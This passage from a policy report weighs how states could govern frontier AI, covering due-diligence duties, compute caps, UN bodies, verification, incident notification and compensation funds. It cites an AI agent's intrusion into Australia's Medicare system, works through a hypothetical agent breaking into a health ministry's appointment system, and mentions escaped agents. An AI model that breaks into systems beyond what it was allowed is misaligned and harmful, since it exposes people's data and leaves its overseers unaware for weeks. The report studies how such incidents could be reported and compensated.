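| Information | An active effort to find out how likely and how serious the harm is | Government testing of dangerous abilities |
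| Precaution | No ignoring of plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain | Limits on a model that shows warning signs before anyone has proved it dangerous |
| Risk assessment | A study of projects that may cause significant harm abroad | A study of foreign effects before a very large training run |
| Notice and consultation | Talks with other states where these are needed to prevent significant harm | Early warning of a dangerous release or an escaped agent |
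| Capability | More from states with more resources and expertise | More from the United States and China than from Malaysia |

By these standards, the United States would have to justify leaving testing and incident reporting largely to the companies. It could cite in its defence the two Anthropic models it had suspended within days in June. That would show that it can act when it learns of a danger, but not that it has a reliable way of learning about one.

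### Why an AI claim would be hard to win

The first obstacle is showing that the duty applies. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would threaten human health and perhaps the environment, so it is closer to the existing cases. An intrusion into a government website has much less in common with them, and Australia would struggle to call the Medicare breach significant after its own deputy prime minister described the impact as minor.

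The International Court of Justice says a state answers for its own failure to regulate private companies, so a claimant harmed by a company need not show that the company was acting for the government. The claimant would still have to show what the government should have done. The US government might reply that it could not have stopped the Medicare agent because OpenAI itself had no record of the breach for 54 days, but a careful government would have required better monitoring.

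Causation matters mainly for compensation. A state can break its duty without causing any damage, but an injured state seeking compensation has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. Scientists can estimate each country's share of the emissions that cause climate change, but nobody can measure a model's share of a cyberattack, especially if the attacker ran a downloaded copy and left no record.

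Suppose a newly released model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack on a country's power grid from 1 to 3 per cent. If an attack then succeeds, the chance that it would not have done so without the model is

(3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 67 per cent

If the model had raised the risk only to 1.2 per cent, the figure would be about 17 per cent. No international court has decided whether either figure would provide enough certainty for an AI claim. The claimant would then have to connect the release to something the government failed to do. The Court has said that a state does not escape responsibility merely because there were other causes, which would help the claimant answer the argument that the attacker could have used a different model.

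Uncertain probabilities are a problem earlier, when a state asks for precautions before anything has happened. In the climate case, the Court could rely on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists can make fairly reliable statements about the climate even though many details are unpredictable. There is no comparable agreement on how likely frontier AI is to cause a disaster. The duty of precaution covers plausible dangers that science has not yet confirmed, but judges would find it much harder to decide how expensive the precautions should be.

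Finally, a claimant needs a court that can hear its case. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so another state could usually sue them there only with their consent or under a treaty that allows it. A state that had suffered no harm would also have to show that the duty was owed to all states, as the Court found for duties to protect the climate. Even then, it could ask the Court to order an end to the wrongful conduct but could not claim compensation for itself. The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu. An advisory opinion would not require either country's consent, and it might at least settle whether the duty covers software.

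### The complaint that controls protect the leaders

Many people in poorer countries fear the opposite, that the leading developer states will restrict AI too much. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, writes that rich countries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", such as going without better health care, farming and education. He argues that pauses and an AI version of the IAEA would entrench rich countries' big companies. He cites a review in which only 7 per cent of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023 came from Latin America and Africa. Png also warns that adopting foreign technical standards may strengthen the governments and companies that wrote them.

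A compute cap could preserve the advantage of the companies that created most of the danger, while latecomers bore much of the burden of reducing it. Suppose a treaty banned all further training runs above 10^25 FLOP. American and Chinese companies would keep the larger models they had already trained, along with the income from them. A Brazilian company that had just raised the money for its first such run could never start it.

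However, a cap also stops the leaders from training ever larger models, and better algorithms would let newcomers catch up without exceeding it. The same algorithms would also weaken the cap as a safety measure, and if the parties lowered it in response, they would shut out the newcomers again. Adjusting the threshold cannot avoid this conflict when the ability that newcomers want also makes a model dangerous.

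The complaint is stronger against export controls, which restrict buyers without necessarily restricting the seller. The November rule on foreign data centres requires licences for chips going to Malaysia but sets no limit on what an American developer may train. It may still be justified, for example if it keeps chips from a reckless developer, but not on the grounds that everyone is making the same sacrifice.

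Much of what LaForge wants for poorer countries does not require training a frontier model. A hospital or a farming service can use a model that has already been trained, and most proposed caps would not restrict that use. This answers the worry that poorer countries will miss out on AI's uses better than the worry that they will depend on other countries for it, since a hospital that relies on a foreign model can lose access if another government orders it cut off.

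### Would including everyone take too long?

Another reply is that a fair process might be too slow to keep anyone safe. Adan sets out this argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* before criticising it. Its proponents say that small groups agree more quickly, that most of the risk comes from a few countries, and that others can adopt the rules later.

Small groups are more likely to reach agreement. If each government independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, two governments would both accept it 90 per cent of the time, 20 would all accept it 36 per cent of the time, and all 193 UN members would accept it about 0.005 per cent of the time. Longer talks would also leave more time for a catastrophe. If the risk of a global one were 1 per cent a year, there would be an almost 5 per cent chance of it happening during five more years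 of talks. Most of the people at risk would live outside the United States and China, so their governments have their own reasons to want the two to agree quickly.

But these figures are a stronger argument against giving every state a veto than against letting every state take part. Adan also doubts that a small group can keep control for long, because AI abilities spread. If a single country fails to stop the publication of software that helps people design biological weapons, everyone is in danger. Countries that had no part in writing the rules may be less willing to enforce them. She mentions an earlier investment treaty and an anti-counterfeiting agreement that seem to have failed partly because the rich countries behind them left others out.

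The argument from urgency therefore supports letting Washington and Beijing move first, but only to set limits on themselves. They can stop their own largest training runs without waiting for 191 other governments. Urgency is a much weaker reason for them to decide alone who else may buy chips, since those rules depend on other countries' cooperation and could long outlast the emergency meant to justify them.

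## What would protect outside states and give them influence?

If the United States and China start by limiting only themselves, other governments will want to know whether those limits hold and how to protect their own people if the limits fail. The proposals for helping these governments differ mainly in whose consent they need. Giving them a vote in a treaty body requires both rivals to agree, but a government can back up its own population register without anyone else's consent.

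### A voice at the United Nations

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, to appoint the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and include two Americans and two Chinese, according to AP (2026). The panel reviews existing research and reports every year. Its role is scientific, not regulatory (Engadget, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*), so it cannot require a developer to show it an unreleased model.

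The Panel's first report, published in July, shows how few countries could check a developer's claims for themselves. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes its finding that only 13 notable models in 2025 came from outside the United States and China. The report calls the institutions needed to assess AI independently "embryonic". Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. This limits what a government could do with a seat on an AI body, since it might not be able to judge what it heard there.

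The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member state. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. The formal result was a summary by the two co-chairs. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", none of which is a limit on frontier AI. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the areas are the promise and side effects of AI, the gaps in computing power and skills, human rights, and the need for cooperation.

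The governments' statements had even less in common. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Access to AI was the only recurring theme that seemed likely to produce commitments. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. If outside states gained more influence, they might therefore use it to ask for more access to AI rather than more restraint.

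Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China. A vote in November suggests that it may also be hard to unite other states through it. A UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Brazil, Egypt, India and China voted for it, according to Накануне.RU's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The United States, Britain and the European Union opposed it. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

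Zambia abstained for a more practical reason, saying that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That meeting takes place in New York in May 2027, and a government that cannot afford to send a specialist will be able to make little use of its equal seat. Citizens may have even less say. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a separate UN commission on AI whose members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE but nobody from civil society.

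The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said in July that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", but that groups of countries need not wait for it. Costa Rica made a modest proposal of this kind, suggesting that willing states agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A small health ministry could then tell at once how serious a warning from abroad was.

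### Votes in a verification body

A future verification body could give outside states votes. The usual model is the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 seats for about 180 member states. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members, mainly states with the most advanced nuclear technology or large uranium production. The General Conference elects the other 22 by region to two-year terms.

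The IAEA's Board of Governors makes most decisions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. In 2006 it voted 27 to three to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Brazil, Egypt and India in favour. A similar AI body could reserve seats for countries that host many chips or make essential equipment, as the IAEA does for uranium producers.

Most states would rarely sit on it. If 167 countries shared 11 new seats a year, each would on average have a turn every

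167 / 11 ≈ 15 years

If small states took turns holding a seat, frontier AI might change drastically between one turn and the next. Groups of small states could instead share a permanent seat, as they do at the International Monetary Fund.

| Model | Who sits | How it decides | Position of a small outside state |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 13 designated and 22 elected states | Usually a simple majority | A vote for two years in every 15 or so |
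| Fund of the Montreal Protocol on ozone | Seven developed and seven developing countries | If consensus fails, two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each group | Its group can block a decision |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | At first only the United States and China | Consensus | No vote |

The Montreal model would protect outside states best, because the leading developer states could not outvote them as a group. The same feature makes it hard to persuade the developer states to accept it. An American diplomat told the General Assembly in February that the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar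 one in 2024, and warned of a "global governance regime". CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that China called for limits and close cooperation at the Security Council in September, but that does not commit China to accept a majority vote about its own data centres.

Outside states would find a right to information easier to win than a vote, and perhaps nearly as useful. States report to the IAEA in confidence, and Krawec expects developers to accept a hardware inventory only if it is also confidential. The verification body could keep the inventories secret and still tell every member whether it had found a violation, found none, or been unable to check. An outside state that was told "unable to check" three months in a row would at least know to strengthen its defences.

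### Inspectors from other countries

Outside states could also do some of the checking. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published on 28 September, proposes that Australia develop the skills to do this. Australia has no frontier developer to protect and no frontier programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. The proposal would fund joint research by the office that handles Australia's nuclear and chemical inspections and the country's AI Safety Institute, which has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years and no mandate for verification. Some of Australia's 160 data centres could volunteer to test monitoring equipment.

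The proposal acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, and suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead. Australia has no frontier laboratory of its own, but it also has commercial interests in American AI because its government wants American AI companies to invest there.

The precedent in the proposal is mixed. In 1996 the negotiators' consensus rule let a single state block the draft of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China have not. A determined outside state can therefore produce a text without the rivals' agreement, but it cannot make them obey it.

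The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. Australia hosts 21 of its facilities, and every member state can see the data, so a country with no seismographs gets the same readings as a nuclear power. Outside states would gain more from an AI treaty that copied this rule than from one that only hired their inspectors. Raw data from inside a data centre would reveal too much to share so widely, but satellite images and customs records of chip shipments might be safe to share.

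If no country satisfied both rivals, each could choose some of the inspectors. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, one side picked Sweden and Switzerland and the other Poland and Czechoslovakia to check that neither brought in reinforcements. The four often split two against two, and inspections at the ports ended in 1956 after the UN Command complained of obstruction in the North. An odd number of countries would avoid ties, though the rivals would then argue over who chose the last one.

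Rival states may find it easier to agree on laboratories than on people. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention send parts of the same sample to at least two laboratories in different countries. A body verifying AI controls could do the same with power readings, after removing anything that identified the site, and could choose the laboratories by lot. A rival that wanted to sway the results would then have to influence several foreign laboratories without knowing which ones would receive the readings.

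Countries could also offer sites for neutral data centres, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions and which the parties would build and guard together. The host would supply land, power and guards. The data centre would be a target on the host's territory, and the host would have no right to see the results unless the treaty gave it one.

### Access in return for controls

Most outside states have little reason to accept controls without getting something in return. They could agree to report chip imports, admit inspectors and not host secret training runs in exchange for AI services, computing power and money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a similar exchange, and more than half a century of experience shows which parts of it have worked.

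| Promise | What happened | What an AI treaty could add |
|---|---|---|
| States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them, and will accept inspections | Almost all kept the promise. Iraq and Libya cheated, and North Korea left | Suspension of benefits for a state that cheats |
| All members may share in civil nuclear technology | The IAEA has helped with cancer treatment, crops and water, but only about 30 countries run power reactors | Named services, amounts and dates |
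| All members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, will negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through separate deals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 | Limits on the leading developer states that start on the same day as everyone else's |

After India used a Canadian reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, supplier states narrowed their promise to share nuclear technology. They formed a group that restricts sales of the most sensitive equipment, such as enrichment plants. Many developing countries saw this as changing the deal after they had signed it. In 2008 the group exempted India from its general ban on civil nuclear trade with states outside the treaty, so India received much of what other states had given up nuclear weapons to obtain, while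 keeping its own.

The promise on disarmament sets no deadline and names no body to rule on whether it has been kept. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only three accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases because it found no legal dispute between the parties. An outside state that accepted AI controls in return for a vague promise of restraint from Washington and Beijing could likewise be unable to enforce that promise.

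The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals, and its text states that their ability to comply will depend on whether richer countries provide money and technology. If a rich country stopped paying, poorer countries therefore had a reason to stop complying. An AI treaty could likewise make each year's inspections depend on that year's delivery of computing power.

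That power need not be expensive to provide. One per cent of a site with a million H100s is 10,000 chips, enough to run 625 copies of a model with a trillion weights at 16 chips per copy. If the recipient used those chips for training instead, it could pass a cap of 10^25 FLOP in a month. The developer states would therefore want to keep control of the chips and supply answers from a finished model, which would leave the recipient dependent on them. The American order that shut off Anthropic's models in June cut off partner countries along with everyone else.

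*Voice and Access in AI* tries to reconcile the two concerns by pairing wider access with "safety assurance", meaning ways to show that recipients will not misuse what they get. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also expects verification to make sharing easier. This could work for chips placed abroad under inspection. It is harder for a downloaded model, because assurances given at the time of the download do not restrain a later government.

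The exchange would also be very uneven. Malaysia could offer inspections of data centres that someone evading the controls might want to rent, whereas Vanuatu has almost nothing to inspect. If benefits depended only on how much a country could contribute to verification, the least influential states would get the least. Funding is also uncertain. Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Baerbock said in July it was too early to give figures for a proposed UN fund for AI.

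### Bargaining as a group

Outside states that cannot get a treaty could put conditions on their own purchases. A government contract might require the developer to report any incident within three days, let a local institute test the model, and give notice before withdrawing it. But a developer will accept these conditions only if the business is worth more than they cost. If n countries each bring in a profit of π a year and the conditions cost C a year, the group needs

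nπ > C

Suppose a developer has revenue of 20 billion dollars a year, gets 0.5 per cent of it from each country, and keeps 30 per cent as profit. Each country then brings in 30 million dollars of profit a year. If one country demanded conditions that cost 150 million dollars a year to meet, the developer would lose less by giving up that country's business. Complying would be worthwhile if at least six countries demanded the same conditions.

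Latin American and Caribbean countries have bought vaccines together since the late 1970s for the same reason. An AI developer will probably respond to joint buying by offering one or two members a discount to leave, so the group needs a rule against separate deals. A contract also cannot override a foreign government. If the US government orders a suspension, the developer will obey, so buyers should have a second model ready.

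Rivalry between the leading developer states gives a group of buyers some leverage on price and access. Chatham House describes buyers' choice as one between closed American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download, and each government would rather not lose customers to the other. The rivalry may do less for safety, because a supplier can also attract buyers by asking fewer questions about how they will use its systems.

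Withholding goods is riskier. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, Washington soon negotiated, but China refines most of the world's supply. Indonesia banned nickel ore exports in 2020 and got refineries, many of them Chinese-owned, but no influence over the products made with the metal. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments could probably demand seats in a verification body if they acted together, since their firms make equipment and memory that every frontier developer needs. Because these governments depend on American protection, they seem much more likely to make a joint request for seats than to jointly withhold goods.

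Indonesia had more success by withholding something of little commercial value. In 2007 it stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, because foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, World Health Organization members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers promise part of their output in a flu pandemic. The promises so far total about a tenth of output. The AI equivalent might be records of attacks on a country's networks, or health data in languages that developers lack. Either would be worth far more if 40 countries supplied it rather than one.

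### Defences that need nobody's permission

States can begin testing without a treaty, because anyone can examine a downloadable model and anyone with an account can query a public one. They can test unreleased models only if the developer agrees, and many of the worst surprises may come from those models. A shared institute would still spread the cost of testing. Australia spends about 7.5 million Australian dollars a year on its institute, so 15 countries could run one of the same size for half a million each. It would be much smaller than Britain's, but its staff could tell all 15 governments whether a foreign warning deserved attention.

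Countries can reduce the harm from an attack wherever it comes from. Estonia keeps copies of its most important state databases in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the building similar protection to an embassy. A state that did this could lose every server at home and still have its land ownership records. It would need a friendly host country, but not the consent of any AI developer. Shared emergency teams also help, because no small country can employ a specialist for every kind of system.

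Defence against an engineered pathogen works in a similar way. In 2022 the South African company Afrigen copied Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine from public information, without Moderna's help, as part of a programme to teach manufacturers in poorer countries. allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026) reports that the General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness in October by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against. The declaration is not binding, but its supporters could still pay for laboratories and vaccine plants themselves. These would be useful against natural diseases even if no AI-assisted attack ever came.

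Domestic defences suit disasters smaller than a complete loss of control over AI, and these also seem to be the more likely ones.

### Warnings and compensation

Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident whose radiation may affect them. A similarly short AI convention could name a contact point in every country, set a deadline for notification, and cover cases in which a developer's system had entered a foreign network or found a dangerous flaw in one.

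The duty to report should fall on the developer as well as its government, because Washington may not know what happened inside an American company. The deadline also needs a sensible starting point. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach after they become aware of it. Under a similar rule, a developer that monitors its agents poorly could learn of an incident months later and still report on time, so the convention would have to require monitoring too.

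The nuclear liability treaties offer an older model for compensation. All claims go to the reactor's operator, which must carry insurance and pay even if no one proves negligence. In return, the law may limit how much it owes. The 1963 Vienna Convention let states set that limit as low as five million dollars. A 1997 revision raised the minimum to roughly 400 million dollars, and a group of mostly Western European countries now guarantees 1.5 billion euros from operators and governments combined.

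Even the highest of these sums is small compared with the cost of a major accident. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ten trillion yen, and 1.5 billion euros would have covered roughly 2 per cent of that. The Soviet Union had joined none of the treaties before Chernobyl and paid nothing to the other countries that the fallout reached.

The gap would be wider for AI. If developers with a combined revenue of 200 billion dollars a year paid 0.5 per cent of it into a fund, the fund would hold ten billion dollars after ten years, without interest. The International Monetary Fund has put the output lost to the COVID-19 pandemic at more than 12 trillion dollars, so the fund would cover less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the losses from a similar disaster. It could fully compensate many ministries for being hacked, provided it kept separate accounts for small and large claims.

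Two other precedents would suit outside states better than a capped fund alone:

- Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state pays for what its launches destroy on the ground, even if a private company owned the object. There is no fixed cap. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for six million Canadian dollars and got three.
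- An insurance pool that Caribbean governments set up in 2007 pays within about two weeks of a storm, based on measurements such as wind speed. Nobody has to prove who caused the damage. A cyber version could pay according to how long a hospital or power grid was down, although a government might be tempted to exaggerate.

The United States and China would have to accept liability for AI like the liability that applies to space objects, and neither has shown any interest in that. Outside states could start an insurance pool by themselves, but they would then pay for risks that others create.

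### A breach at a health ministry

Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into the appointment system of a health ministry in a country of ten million people, with the same delays as in the Medicare breach. The developer notices after 54 days and emails the ministry after 83, and the ministry closes the flaw five days later. On day 60 a criminal finds the same flaw and steals patient records, which costs the country four million dollars.

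| Measure | What changes | Day the flaw closes | Theft prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88 | No |
| A seat at the UN Dialogue | The minister can raise the case at the next yearly meeting | 88 | No |
| A vote in a body that verifies a compute cap, or inspectors in its service | Nothing, because the agent's training broke no cap | 88 | No |
| Early access to a strong model for finding flaws | The ministry may find the flaw before the agent does | Perhaps before day 0 | Perhaps |
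| A duty to notify within 72 hours of noticing | The warning arrives by day 57 | 62 | No |
| The same duty, and a contact point that closes flaws within a day | The ministry acts at once | 58 | Yes |
| Live monitoring by the developer, a warning within 48 hours, and the same contact point | The developer notices during the breach | 3 | Yes |
| A compensation fund | The country may recover some of its loss | 88 | No |

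A purchasing contract would have the same effect as the duty to notify, but only if the ministry's country bought from this developer or belonged to a group whose contracts covered all members' networks.

The claim on the fund would be harder than it looks, because the agent did almost no damage, the flaw was the ministry's own, and a criminal took the records. Liability without proof of negligence would cover only the damage the agent did, which might be the cost of a day's repairs. To recover the four million dollars, the country would have to show that the developer broke a duty to warn it in time, so without a notification rule it may have little to claim.

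The shorter deadline also fails by two days unless someone at the ministry reads the message and can act on it. The ministry could arrange that itself within weeks, at the cost of a few salaries. Live monitoring would close the flaw another 55 days sooner, but it has to happen inside the developer, and only the American government can readily order it there.
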